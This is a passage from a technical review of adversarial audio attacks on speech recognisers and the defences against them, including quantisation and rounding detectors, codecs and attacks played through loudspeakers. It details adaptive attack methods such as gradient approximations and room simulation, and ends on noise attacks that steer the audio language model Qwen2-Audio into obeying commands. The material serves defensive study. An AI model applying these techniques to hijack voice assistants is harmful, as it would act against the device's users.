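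The first of two hybrid detectors, the joint-score version, uses the mean entropy and the precision-diversity score. The second, the multi-precision version, leaves out the transcripts and uses the mean entropy in each of the three formats. Both learn the usual range of these values from 100 clean recordings. Against ordinary attacks on the German CTC models, the joint-score version had an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.95 or 0.96 for DistriBlock alone. The multi-precision version scored about the same as DistriBlock.

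The results changed when the attacker optimised against each detector. The table gives the range over the three German CTC models.

| Detector | SNR of adaptive attack | AUC under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PVP | 17.4 to 18.8 dB | 0.47 to 0.48 |
| DistriBlock | 14.5 to 15.3 dB | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| Joint-score hybrid | 8.4 to 10.1 dB | 0.63 to 0.64 |
| Multi-precision hybrid | −0.5 to 3.6 dB | 0.47 to 0.53 |

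All the attacks still produced the target sentence, but they needed much louder perturbations against the hybrids. The multi-precision version had the largest effect, probably because the attacker must make the recogniser confident in the target in every format, not just make it output the same words. At −0.5 dB, the perturbation has slightly more energy than the speech, and a listener would hear it as loud noise.

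Yet the multi-precision detector was no better than guessing against these attacks. The protection therefore depends on a person hearing the noise and acting on it, which may not happen if the device is in an empty room or the attacker hides the perturbation in music. Pizarro and colleagues report no listening test. They based the adaptive attack on Carlini–Wagner, which does not shape the perturbation to fit human hearing, so a psychoacoustic version might be harder to notice at the same SNR.

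### Integer formats and playback

PVP switches among three formats, none of them integer, so it would not work on a low-power chip that supports only integer arithmetic. Pizarro and colleagues rejected switching between integer precisions because they expected it to harm clean transcription, but they did not test this on speech. The harm might be small at 8 bits, since Feng and colleagues found that Whisper-small had almost the same WER in W8A8 as in floating point. A phone could run the W8A8 model normally and use a floating-point copy to check sensitive commands. For Whisper-small, the weights of both copies would need about 1.2 gigabytes, compared with 0.24 for the W8A8 model alone. The two copies could still produce different transcripts despite having similar average error rates, so a developer would first need to measure how often they disagree on clean speech.

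Neither speech study tested adversarial audio played through a loudspeaker. A perturbation that works in a room needs some tolerance to noise and filtering, and the same tolerance might help it survive a change of numerical format, which would leave less disagreement to detect. Liu and Ditzler's results suggest the opposite, since the attack designed for playback produced the largest rounding errors of the three. However, they fed the recordings to DeepSpeech as files, and the activation rounding they used can be much coarser than a switch between FP32 and FP16.

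## Rounding the recording instead of the model

The term "quantisation defence" can also refer to rounding the recording before it reaches the recogniser. Waveform rounding rounds each sample once to a coarse grid and leaves the network unchanged, whereas a W8A8 model rounds the network's weights and activations but not the recording. Waveform rounding doesn't make the model smaller or faster, but it works with any recogniser, including a commercial service whose model the user cannot change.

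### Rounding to multiples of Q

The usual method rounds each 16-bit sample to the nearest multiple of a step size Q, commonly 256, 512 or 1,024. With Q = 256, a clean sample of 620 rounds to 512. If a perturbation adds 10, the sample is 630 and still rounds to 512. If it adds 50, the sample is 670 and rounds to 768, one step higher.

If samples are spread evenly within each rounding step, the rounding error has a root-mean-square size of Q/√12, where Q is the step size. The table, calculated for this report, compares this noise with speech at a root-mean-square level of 1,640 units, or 5% of full volume.

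| Q | Equivalent bits | Largest error | Typical error | Level relative to speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | 128 units | 74 units | −27 dB |
| 512 | 7 | 256 units | 148 units | −21 dB |
| 1,024 | 6 | 512 units | 296 units | −15 dB |

Many attacks are of similar size. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) reports that Carlini and Wagner's perturbations change a sample by at most 100 units, and those of Qin and colleagues by at most 400. Both limits are below 512 units, which is half a step at Q = 1,024. Rounding still does not simply delete these perturbations, because clean speech samples do not lie on multiples of Q.

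The effect of rounding depends on how loud the speech is at that moment. In a pause, the clean and attacked samples may both be smaller than Q/2, so both round to zero and the perturbation disappears. In a loud vowel, the samples cross many steps and rounding acts like added noise, which leaves the perturbation intact on average. A larger Q removes more of the perturbation, but also more of the faint speech sounds.

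### Using rounding to detect attacks

Hussain and colleagues used waveform rounding to detect attacks. Their detector, like Liu and Ditzler's, compares two transcripts by their character error rate (CER), but it transforms the recording instead of the activations. To round the recording, they reduced each sample to 6 bits, which corresponds to Q = 1,024 if the levels are evenly spaced over the 16-bit range.

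The tests used four white-box attacks on 100 Common Voice recordings, fed to the recognisers as files. The Carlini–Wagner attack and an untargeted universal perturbation (one signal that disrupts many recordings) were made for DeepSpeech. Two targeted attacks by Qin and colleagues were made for Lingvo, a recogniser from Google. One keeps the added noise below the masking threshold, and the other simulates rooms during optimisation because it is meant to work when played aloud.

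With rounding, the detector's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.99 for Carlini–Wagner, 1.00 for the masked attack, 0.93 for the room-simulating attack and 0.92 for the universal perturbation. Four other transformations, including down-sampling and filtering, each scored 1.00 on all three targeted attacks. Rounding took a thousandth of a second per recording, while a DeepSpeech transcription took 2.5 seconds on the same processor, so most of the detector's running time is spent transcribing each recording twice.

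Rounding sometimes recovered the true sentence as well. The masked attack had caused one recording to be transcribed as "hey google", but after rounding, the transcript was "this is no place for you", which the speaker had actually said. With the room-simulating attack, rounding only changed "hey google cancel my medical appointment" to "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment", so an assistant that acted on the new transcript might still have cancelled the appointment.

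### An attack that fools both transcripts

Hussain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. The adaptive attack on DeepSpeech minimises

ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ(g(x + δ), t)

where g is the transformation and t the target sentence. As in the attack on Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP), the aim is to make the transcripts agree. The attack starts with a limit of 500 units per sample and lowers it by a fifth each time it succeeds. To get gradients through the rounding, it uses the straight-through estimator.

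The table shows the average peak of the resulting perturbations, the share that still produced the exact target after the transformation, and the detector's AUC.

| Transformation | Starting limit | Average peak | Exact target after transformation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | 72% | 0.45 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 500 | 215 | 81% | 0.11 |
| Down-sampling | 500 | 342 | 78% | 0.31 |
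| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | 0% | 0.97 |
| Linear predictive coding | 500 | 500 | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | 31% | 0.48 |
| Linear predictive coding | 4,000 | 2,167 | 73% | 0.21 |

The perturbations had an average peak of 215 units, well below half a 6-bit step (512 units), yet 81% of them survived the rounding completely. This is direct evidence from speech that rounding does not always remove a perturbation smaller than half a step. The AUC of 0.11 is far worse than guessing because the two transcripts agreed more closely for attacked recordings than for clean ones.

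The defence made the attack louder, raising the perturbation's average peak from 81 to 215 units, or by about 8.5 dB. But at 36.7 dB below the peak of the speech, the perturbation was still quieter than in Carlini and Wagner's original experiment, where it averaged 31 dB below.

Two transformations resisted the attack much better. Mel inversion reduces the recording to the energy in 80 frequency bands and reconstructs a waveform from those energies. Linear predictive coding models each short stretch of speech as a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then passes random noise through the filter to produce new speech. To remain effective after either transformation, a perturbation has to alter the features that carry the words, and the attack needed a perturbation of more than 2,000 units to defeat the detector.

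Part of this advantage may come from a weak search by the attack. With a limit of 500 units, the adaptive attack on mel inversion produced the target on only 34% of the untransformed recordings, although 81 units were enough to fool DeepSpeech alone. The second loss term evidently made the optimisation much harder, and a better method might find quieter perturbations.

### Spoiling the attack without restoring the meaning

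A defender may instead use only the rounded recording. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* on Seamless, a model that translates speech into text or speech in another language. They used a white-box attack to try to make Seamless output one of five insulting sentences, such as "Are you insane?", for 12 recordings in six languages. They also generated music that produced such a translation without any speech.

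The table shows how many attacks with English as the target language succeeded after each kind of processing. An attack counted as successful if the translation meant roughly the same thing as the attacker's sentence.

| Processing | Perturbed speech | Music |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 of 60 | 9 of 10 |
| Added noise, 64 dB below the signal | 45 of 60 | 7 of 10 |
| Low-pass filter at 6 kHz | 35 of 60 | 8 of 10 |
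| MP3 at 64 kilobits per second | 27 of 60 | 8 of 10 |
| Resampling at 12 kHz | 21 of 60 | 4 of 10 |
| 8-bit rounding | 12 of 60 | 4 of 10 |

Rounding stopped more attacks on speech than any other method, but it rarely recovered what the speaker had said, so most listeners would have received neither the insult nor a usable translation. The average semantic similarity between the translation and the original rose only from 0.03 to 0.14. On the same scale, two pairs of unrelated sentences scored 0.05 and 0.09, and two pairs of paraphrases scored 0.56 and 0.71.

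Eight-bit rounding probably worked because the attack algorithm stops as soon as the translation matches the target, which leaves little margin. Even noise 64 dB below the signal, with less than a thousandth of its amplitude, stopped seven attacks. The perturbations were not especially small. Liu and colleagues allowed a strength of 0.1, or over 3,000 units if full volume is 1, while 8-bit rounding over the full range adds only about 74 units of noise. The rounding must therefore have pushed the output back across a nearby decision boundary without removing the perturbation. Liu and colleagues did not test an attack designed to survive the rounding.

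### Why rounding failed against PhantomSound

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *PhantomSound*, using a black-box attack on speech services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The attacker sees only the transcript the service returns. The attack adds short sounds resembling phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, to a spoken command. For example, it can change "turn right" to "turn left".

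Guo and colleagues made 1,190 adversarial recordings from 20 clean ones, rounded them with Q = 256, 512 and 1,024, and submitted them as files. Rounding affected only IBM's service, where the attack's success rate fell to 73%, 61% and 47% respectively. Reducing the sampling rate from 16 to 8 kHz affected more services, lowering the success rate from 100% to 63.3% for Google, 71.4% for IBM, 87.5% for Amazon and 92.4% for Microsoft.

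The type of perturbation probably explains much of the difference. A sound that resembles a phoneme contributes to the word just as the speaker's voice does, so rounding that leaves speech intelligible should leave the added sound intelligible too. In a listening test, most participants could hear the perturbations at close range, although fewer than half found them abnormal. The attack also only has to change a word or two, whereas Carlini and Wagner's must get a whole sentence right.

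### Roles reversed in an audio CAPTCHA

Websites use audio CAPTCHAs, in which the user types the words in a recording, to tell people from automated programs. *aaeCAPTCHA* (Hossen and Hei, 2022) added adversarial perturbations to these recordings so that speech recognisers would fail while people could still understand them. Here the website defends itself with the perturbations, and the attacker rounds the waveform to try to remove them before running a recogniser.

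The researchers used projected gradient descent (PGD) to make untargeted perturbations for DeepSpeech on 500 LibriSpeech recordings, changing each audio sample by at most 350 units. They allowed the perturbation to be audible as long as the words remained clear, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) averaged 15.9 dB. They then ran the same recordings through other recognisers.

The table shows how often each recogniser transcribed a recording perfectly. For the last column, the website optimised the perturbation to survive the rounding, using backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

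| Recogniser | Clean | Perturbed | Perturbed, then rounded (Q = 1,024) | Rounded, website expected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jasper | 84.4% | 4.4% | 16.4% | 6.0% |
| Lingvo | 82.2% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Google | 61.6% | 17.6% | 23.4% | 18.4% |
| IBM Watson | 63.8% | 5.6% | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| Wit.ai | 68.0% | 12.2% | 17.2% | 16.4% |

Rounding never recovered a perfect transcript from DeepSpeech, the model for which Hossen and Hei had made the perturbations. At Q = 1,024, it lowered DeepSpeech's word error rate (WER) against the true sentences only from 111.9% to 87.7%. Rounding helped more with other models, to which the perturbations had transferred, and most with Jasper, a convolutional recogniser whose WER fell from 56.3% to 31.4%.

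When the website anticipated the rounding, Jasper lost most of its gain and the SNR fell by only 0.3 dB. The rate barely changed for Lingvo and Wit.ai, and it stayed the same or rose slightly for two recognisers not shown here, so Hossen and Hei's figures do not support their claim of a significant reduction for all the recognisers. Even at its best, rounding gave Jasper only 16.4% perfect transcripts, compared with 84.4% on clean speech. Retraining Jasper on recordings attacked with PGD solved the puzzles more often, raising the rate to 34.8%.

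### MP3 and Opus

Perceptual codecs compress sound by storing less of what people are unlikely to hear. An MP3 encoder splits the sound into frequency bands, estimates the masking threshold in each and uses coarser steps where louder sounds will cover the error. Its step size therefore varies with frequency and over time, unlike the fixed Q of waveform rounding. Opus, a newer format for calls and streaming, combines a speech coder based on linear prediction with a coder that works on frequency bands.

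A perceptual codec can discard the part of the sound below the masking threshold, so compression might remove a perturbation hidden there. Compression did little against the perturbations in the CAPTCHA study, which were loud enough to hear. MP3 lowered DeepSpeech's WER from 111.9% to 99.1%, and Opus, AAC and Speex lowered it by less. None of them produced a perfect transcript. MP3 raised the WER of Google's service from 34.8% to 51.4%. An attacker can also include compression in the optimisation, and Hossen and Hei note that Carlini and Wagner had already made perturbations that survive MP3.

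### Residual vector quantisation

Neural codecs learn how to compress sound from data. An encoder network turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, the codec replaces each vector with entries from fixed lists called codebooks, and a decoder network turns the entries back into sound. With residual vector quantisation, the first codebook gives a rough approximation and each later one approximates the error that remains. The result is the sum of the chosen entries:

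z_q = Q₁(r₁) + Q₂(r₂) + … + Q_N(r_N), with r₁ = E(x) and rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − Qₖ(rₖ)

E(x) is the encoder's output, rₖ the error left before stage k, and Qₖ(rₖ) the entry in codebook k closest to that error.

An example with single numbers shows how this affects a perturbation. Suppose the three codebooks contain {0, 5, 10}, {−2, 0, 2} and {−0.4, 0, 0.4}, and the encoder's output is 7.3. The codec selects 5, which leaves 2.3, then 2, which leaves 0.3, and then 0.4, for a total of 7.4. If a perturbation lowers the output to 7.1, the codec selects 5, 2 and 0, for a total of 7.0. The first two codebooks alone would give 7 in both cases and remove the perturbation, but with the third added, the perturbation still changes the total.

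Using fewer codebooks can also enlarge a change. If a codec has only the first codebook and the perturbation raises the output from 7.3 to 7.6, the nearest entry changes from 5 to 10, so a shift of 0.3 becomes a jump of 5.

Real codebooks have many more entries, and each entry is a vector. EnCodec, for example, encodes 75 frames per second using codebooks of 1,024 entries, so specifying an entry takes 10 bits. Six codebooks therefore need 75 · 6 · 10 = 4,500 bits per second, compared with 256,000 for the original 16-bit waveform.

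### Neural codecs in front of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) placed three neural codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) in front of the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. In the first version of their paper, *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs*, they concluded that the codecs' protection persisted under adaptive attack. They withdrew that conclusion in the revised version, retitled *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*.

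All the attacks were white-box, untargeted and digital, and used recordings from the clean LibriSpeech test set. In the first experiments, PGD computed the perturbation against the recogniser alone, without the codec. Whisper's WER was lowest with about four to eight codebooks. The codec damaged the speech itself when it used very few codebooks and preserved the perturbation when it used many.

Prescott and colleagues also counted how many of the chosen codebook entries changed under attack. The WER rose only slightly until about 80% to 90% of the entries had changed, and then rose sharply. A codec can therefore protect the transcript without mapping the clean and attacked recordings to the same code.

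The table gives the WER against the true sentences with a limit of 0.01, or about 328 units if full volume is 1. The PGD results come from the first version. The adaptive results come from the revised version and use BPDA combined with expectation over transformation (EOT). The codecs ran at about 4.5 kilobits per second, although the revised version gives 8 for MP3.

| Codec | Whisper, PGD | Whisper, BPDA and EOT | wav2vec 2.0, PGD | wav2vec 2.0, BPDA and EOT |
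|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.06% | – | 23.23% | – |
| MP3 | 29.50% | 104.69% | 23.30% | 24.15% |
| Opus | 40.47% | 32.57% | 38.77% | 29.94% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 38.96% | 11.15% | 11.68% | 10.01% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 26.91% | 8.70% | 10.84% | 7.76% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 32.06% | 10.77% | 10.21% | 7.81% |

MP3 and Opus compression greatly reduced Whisper's errors under the PGD attack. For wav2vec 2.0, Opus raised the WER from 23.2% to 38.8%, and MP3 gave no benefit. One likely reason is that the attack had harmed wav2vec 2.0 much less than Whisper, so the damage from heavy compression outweighed the benefit. Resampling, which distorts speech less, reduced wav2vec 2.0's WER to 14.3%. A codec that protects one recogniser may therefore not protect another.

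### When knowing the defence makes the attack worse

The adaptive results for the neural codecs look too good. With DAC in front of Whisper, an attacker who ignored the codec caused a WER of 26.9%, while one who took it into account caused only 8.7%. An informed attacker should not do worse, so the search for an adaptive attack probably failed. The informed attacker also did worse with the other neural codecs, and this was true for all three codecs with both recognisers. With MP3 in front of Whisper, by contrast, the adaptive attack raised the WER from 29.5% to 104.7%.

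The cause is probably the approximate gradient. BPDA treated the codec as if its output were the same as its input. This is reasonable for waveform rounding, which moves each sample by at most half a step. A neural codec generates a new waveform that may sound similar but differ greatly sample by sample, so the approximation can point the attack in a poor direction. Hussain and colleagues found that the straight-through estimator also failed for mel inversion and linear predictive coding, and they had to write differentiable versions of both.

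For the revised paper, Prescott and colleagues developed a stronger attack, SoftVQ-PGD, which uses a smooth approximation of the codebooks. A standard way to build one is to replace the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries, where entry cⱼ has a weight proportional to

exp(−‖r − cⱼ‖² / T)

Here r is the vector to be quantised. A small T gives nearly all the weight to the nearest entry, as in the real codec, while a larger T lets the attacker see how a small change in r would shift the weights.

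SoftVQ-PGD made much more progress than BPDA and generally caused the highest WER of the three attacks. With a limit of 0.005, the difference was largest for codecs with few or a moderate number of codebooks, which had looked safest. The advantage of using four to eight codebooks mostly disappeared. Under SoftVQ-PGD, adding codebooks often lowered the WER or made no difference, except for DAC with Whisper. Prescott and colleagues conclude that the earlier optimum resulted from the attack used to find it, not from a property of residual vector quantisation.

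### What carries over to a W8A8 model

The failure of BPDA on neural codecs is no reason to expect a W8A8 model to resist it too. At 4.5 kilobits per second, a codec keeps less than 2% of the bits in the original waveform and then generates new sound, while a W8A8 model rounds each activation separately to a nearby value, as waveform rounding does with samples. The adaptive attack on WaveGuard is therefore the better guide, and in that attack the straight-through estimator was enough to defeat 6-bit rounding. The estimator may be less accurate for a W8A8 model, which has many rounded layers instead of one rounded input, but each rounding step is also finer.

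An 8-bit waveform grid must cover the full range from silence to maximum volume, so speech at 1,640 units typically spans only about a dozen of its 256 levels. Engineers fit an 8-bit activation grid to the values that occur in a layer. If those values are spread evenly over the grid, the rounding noise is 20 · log₁₀(256), or about 48 dB, below the signal, compared with 27 dB for the waveform. This original calculation is a best case, because a few very large activations would make the steps coarser and every layer adds noise. Still, 8-bit waveform rounding probably disturbs a perturbation more than any single layer of a well-calibrated W8A8 model does.

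The speech-translation result is therefore an unsafe basis for trusting W8A8. Rounding the waveform to 8 bits stopped 40 of the 52 successful attacks, but the attacks had almost no margin and the noise was relatively strong. A W8A8 model might stop some of the same attacks, though probably fewer. PhantomSound's results should carry over more directly, since finer steps are unlikely to stop a perturbation that survives the coarser noise of waveform rounding.

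The codec study is also relevant to choosing a bit width. A developer who tested W2, W4 and W8 models only with PGD perturbations made on the full-precision model might find an apparent optimum in the middle, as Prescott and colleagues did with codebooks. The developer would need to repeat the comparison with an attack that optimises through each model's own rounding.

A developer could also round the waveform before passing it to a W8A8 recogniser, but none of these studies tested that combination. The attacker would have one more rounding step to approximate, and the perturbation might need to be louder, as it did for WaveGuard. The developer would also have to check the effect on clean speech, because the errors from rounding the waveform and the activations could add up.

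## What changes when the attack is played through the air

Almost all the attacks described so far reached the recogniser as audio files. A voice assistant receives only what its microphone picks up, after a loudspeaker, the air and the walls have changed the sound. These changes defeat most perturbations made for files. Attackers have responded by making perturbations that work in many different rooms, and these could be harder or easier for a quantised recogniser to resist.

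### From the loudspeaker to the recogniser

Suppose a loudspeaker plays speech x with a perturbation δ already added. The microphone's signal is approximately

r = m ∗ (h ∗ l ∗ (x + δ) + n)

where l, h and m are filters that describe the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone, and n is background noise. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which turns each sample into a weighted sum of itself and earlier samples. For the room, this means

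(h ∗ x)(k) = h(0) · x(k) + h(1) · x(k − 1) + … + h(M − 1) · x(k − M + 1)

The filter h, called the room impulse response, is what a perfect microphone would record after a single sharp click. The direct sound arrives first, followed by the echoes, and M is the filter's length in samples. In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) point out that h depends on the size of the room, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the reflections from walls, furniture and people. An attacker without access to the room has practically no chance of predicting h exactly.

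If a person speaks while the attacker plays only the perturbation, the two sounds take different paths:

r = m ∗ (h₁ ∗ x + h₂ ∗ l ∗ δ + n)

When the attack is played through the air, the attacker also has to match the timing of the speech, and the loudness of the perturbation relative to the speech depends on where everyone stands.

Loudspeakers and microphones have limited bandwidth. *AS2T* (2022), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, describes how they also amplify some frequencies and weaken others. A perturbation that relies on a precise balance between frequencies therefore reaches the model with that balance changed.

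Echoes change this balance further. Suppose a reflection travels 1.7 metres further than the direct sound and arrives 5 milliseconds later at half the amplitude. At 1,200 Hz, 5 milliseconds is exactly six cycles, so the reflection adds to the direct sound and the amplitude grows by half. At 1,100 Hz it is five and a half cycles, so the reflection partly cancels the direct sound and the amplitude falls by half. If someone moves the microphone so that the reflection travels another 14 centimetres, the two frequencies roughly swap places.

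The direct sound weakens by about 6 dB each time the distance from the loudspeaker doubles, while the echoes stay at a similar level across the room. A distant microphone therefore records more echo and background noise relative to the direct sound. The noise can easily drown out a quiet perturbation. If the perturbation is 35 dB below the speech and the noise is 20 dB below it, the noise has about 32 times the perturbation's energy.

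Many devices also adjust the microphone's gain automatically. A constant gain scales the speech and the perturbation equally, but a gain that varies during the recording distorts both, and too much gain clips the loudest samples. Gain could also change the effect of static quantisation, which fixes the activation step sizes in advance. In a layer whose output is proportional to the input volume, halving the volume halves the number of steps that the perturbation spans.

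Finally, the attacker cannot control exactly when the recogniser's analysis windows begin. Whisper starts a new window every 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples, so the same sound can line up with the windows in 160 ways. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) warn in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* that an attack can fit one alignment too closely and fail on the others. Bhattacharya and colleagues simulated a larger timing error by delaying the perturbation by up to half a second relative to a spoken command. Perturbations from projected gradient descent (PGD) tolerated the delay better than those from the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

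### Why perturbations made for files usually fail

According to *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019), an attack that works as a file may fail through a loudspeaker, because playback degrades the fine detail of the perturbation. *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that the Carlini–Wagner attack, which succeeded on every file in the original experiment, does not work when someone plays and records the result.

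Attacks on newer models also work less well when played aloud than when supplied as files. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, a large language model that accepts sound as input. Their attacks succeeded in 100% of trials as files, but those not prepared for playback never succeeded through a laptop loudspeaker and a phone. In Protopopov (2026), *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, attacks on wav2vec 2.0 that were optimised without simulated rooms also had a 0% success rate.

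An attack's failure when played through the air is only weak evidence that rounding would stop the same perturbation. An echo can halve one frequency component of a perturbation and enlarge its neighbour, a change about as large as the perturbation itself. Rounding in a well-calibrated W8A8 model usually causes a much smaller disturbance.

### Optimising over many rooms

An attacker can prepare for playback with expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that averages the loss over random changes. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, applied it to DeepSpeech by minimising the average of

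ℓ(h ∗ (x + B(δ)) + w, t) + c · ‖δ‖

over 615 measured room impulse responses h and random noise w. The filter B keeps the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, a range that loudspeakers and microphones reproduce well. The attack is white-box and targeted, and DeepSpeech was not quantised.

Yakura and Sakuma hid three short phrases in two pieces of music and played each recording ten times in a meeting room, with the microphone half a metre away. They also broadcast the recordings over FM radio. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the quietest perturbations that reached each success rate by both routes, with the music as the signal.

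| Music | Target phrase | 100% success | At least 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach, cello | hello world | 9.3 dB | 11.9 dB |
| Bach, cello | open the door | 5.3 dB | 6.6 dB |
| Bach, cello | ok google | 0.2 dB | 4.2 dB |
| Owl City, song | hello world | 11.8 dB | 12.2 dB |
| Owl City, song | open the door | 13.4 dB | 14.6 dB |
| Owl City, song | ok google | 2.6 dB | 8.7 dB |

These perturbations are loud, and at 0.2 dB they have almost as much energy as the music. In a listening test with 25 people per recording, between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal. But nobody heard the hidden phrase, and at most 8% picked it correctly from a list of eight.

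Making the attack reliable required between 0.4 and 6.1 dB of extra loudness. The quieter perturbations, which worked only some of the time, probably lay closer to the decision boundary than the reliable ones, so a slight change from rounding could be enough to alter the transcription.

Selection also improved the results. For each combination of music and phrase, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours. The table therefore describes the best perturbations for one room and one set of equipment. Schönherr and colleagues object that an attacker would need physical access to the room to run these tests.

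Simulating rooms let Yakura and Sakuma use a quieter perturbation, because they could put its energy where it would survive. With the full method, the signal-to-noise ratios for "hello world" were 9.3 and 11.8 dB. When they left out the impulse responses and used only the band-pass filter and noise, they needed a louder perturbation, at about −4 dB. Even the full method's perturbation is loud compared with one made for a file, which has far less to withstand.

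Schönherr and colleagues did not need access to the room because they simulated random room sizes, positions and echo times. They attacked Kaldi, an older type of recogniser that combines a neural network with a separate search for the most likely words. They made 20 recordings for each setting and played the usable ones five times each in a room with adjustable echo. The table shows the word error rate (WER) against the attacker's target and, in brackets, how many recordings produced the exact target. The columns give the length of the simulated echo, assuming 16,000 samples per second. Reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fall by 60 dB.

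| Reverberation time of the real room | 32 ms simulated | 64 ms simulated | 512 ms simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42.2% (5) | 34.9% (5) | 33.3% (2) |
| 0.51 s | 68.9% (1) | 56.4% (2) | 42.0% (2) |
| 0.65 s | 91.6% (0) | 88.0% (0) | 68.7% (2) |
| Segmental SNR | 7.6 dB | 7.7 dB | 3.2 dB |

Longer simulated echoes lowered the WER in every room, but the longest also made the perturbation more than 4 dB louder and took four times as long to compute. Most recordings still failed to produce the exact sentence, but Schönherr and colleagues argue that an attacker can prepare many recordings and needs only one that works. The same perturbations worked in some other rooms, including once when the loudspeaker stood outside an office with the door open.

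Attacks tailored to the real room did worse than generic ones. For speech, their WER was 65.0%, compared with 42.2% for the generic attacks. Training over many different rooms evidently made the perturbations more broadly tolerant than matching the real room did. That tolerance might extend to rounding, although Schönherr and colleagues did not test a quantised model.

Other attackers may instead model particular devices. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a paper on systems that verify a speaker's identity, describes a neural network that predicts how a recording will sound after it is played on one device and recorded on another.

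### Audibility, success and computing time

Hiding a perturbation below the masking threshold restricts where the attacker can put energy, which should make it harder for the attack to survive playback. In Schönherr and colleagues' shortest simulation, the hearing limits improved the segmental SNR from 7.6 to 11.5 dB, but the WER against the target rose from 42.2% to 70.0% and no recording produced the exact target sentence. Ettenhofer and colleagues simulated new rooms at every optimisation step and also found that using a hearing model made attacks less noticeable but raised the WER.

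Protopopov reports the opposite for wav2vec 2.0. The attack simulated more than 700 rooms at once, along with device filters and random time shifts. A weight λ controlled the penalty for exceeding the masking threshold. For each setting, Protopopov played one adversarial recording ten times through a small portable loudspeaker and captured it with a laptop. The table gives the share of playbacks that produced the exact target, with the WER against the target in brackets.

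| Simulated during optimisation | No masking penalty (λ = 0) | Masking penalty (λ = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Devices, rooms and time shifts | 0% (44%) | 40% (9%) |
| Rooms and time shifts | 0% (45%) | 20% (20%) |
| Devices and rooms | 0% (83%) | 10% (24%) |
| Devices and time shifts | 0% (86%) | 0% (87%) |

Longer optimisation, rather than the masking penalty, may have improved the attack. The method raises λ only when the target appears in every simulated room, so the attack must succeed across all the rooms repeatedly to reach λ = 0.15. With all three simulations, this took 11.5 hours instead of 1.0, and the extra optimisation alone could have made the perturbation more tolerant. Running the λ = 0 attack for 11.5 hours would separate the two explanations.

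The perturbation still sounded like noise in the recording, and Protopopov stopped raising λ because higher values needed exponentially more computation. The paper gives no SNR, so its results cannot show how loud the perturbation had to be. They suggest that an attacker can use more computing time to make the attack more likely to succeed and somewhat harder to notice, and that measuring only loudness understates what a determined attacker can do.

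### Two predictions for a quantised recogniser

A perturbation that still works after being played through the air might also survive the rounding in a quantised model, because it is larger and the attacker has given it more margin. Alternatively, the distortion from the room might use up most of that margin, so that a small extra error from rounding makes the attack fail.

Suppose that 80% of perturbations survive playback and 90% survive rounding when tested as files. If the two effects were independent, 72% would survive both. Shared tolerance predicts that more than 72% will survive both, up to a limit of 80%, while accumulation predicts that fewer than 72% will.

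A rough comparison of noise levels suggests that an attack that works reliably despite the noise in several rooms will rarely fail because of rounding. If background noise is 20 dB below the speech and rounding noise is 48 dB below the signal, the best case calculated earlier for one W8A8 layer, rounding adds only about a six-hundredth as much energy as the room noise.

Several tests on audio files suggest the same. Pizarro and colleagues found that louder perturbations more often survived changes of floating-point format. The loud, speech-like additions in PhantomSound withstood waveform rounding on three of four commercial services. Hussain and colleagues' detector, which rounded the waveform to 6 bits, was less accurate against the version of Qin and colleagues' attack that simulates rooms than against the version that only hides below the masking threshold.

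*Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports tests on Whisper-small of a voting version of Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP), the defence that runs a model in several number formats. The attacks were made on files and were untargeted, so a higher WER against the true sentences means a more successful attack. The vote reduced the WER from 61.1% to 45.6% for ordinary PGD, but only from 78.8% to 78.3% for VMI-FGSM, which averages gradients from nearby inputs so that the attack transfers better. For the study's own attack, which resynthesises the speech with a vocoder, the WER rose from 75.4% to 78.6% with the defence. Changing the format evidently did little against perturbations that still work under a broad range of changes, although none of these tests used 8-bit integers.

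Liu and Ditzler found that activation rounding disturbed Yakura and Sakuma's attack the most. This is the main counterexample to the simple idea that a perturbation built to work in rooms tolerates any disturbance, although a change in the transcript does not show whether the attacker's phrase survived.

### Noise attacks on an audio-language model

Sadasivan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for accumulation. They compared defences on an original adversarial file and on a recording of the same sound. Their white-box, targeted attack is a few seconds of noise with no speech in it, optimised to make Qwen2-Audio respond as if someone had said "Hey Qwen" or given a command. They do not mention quantising the model.

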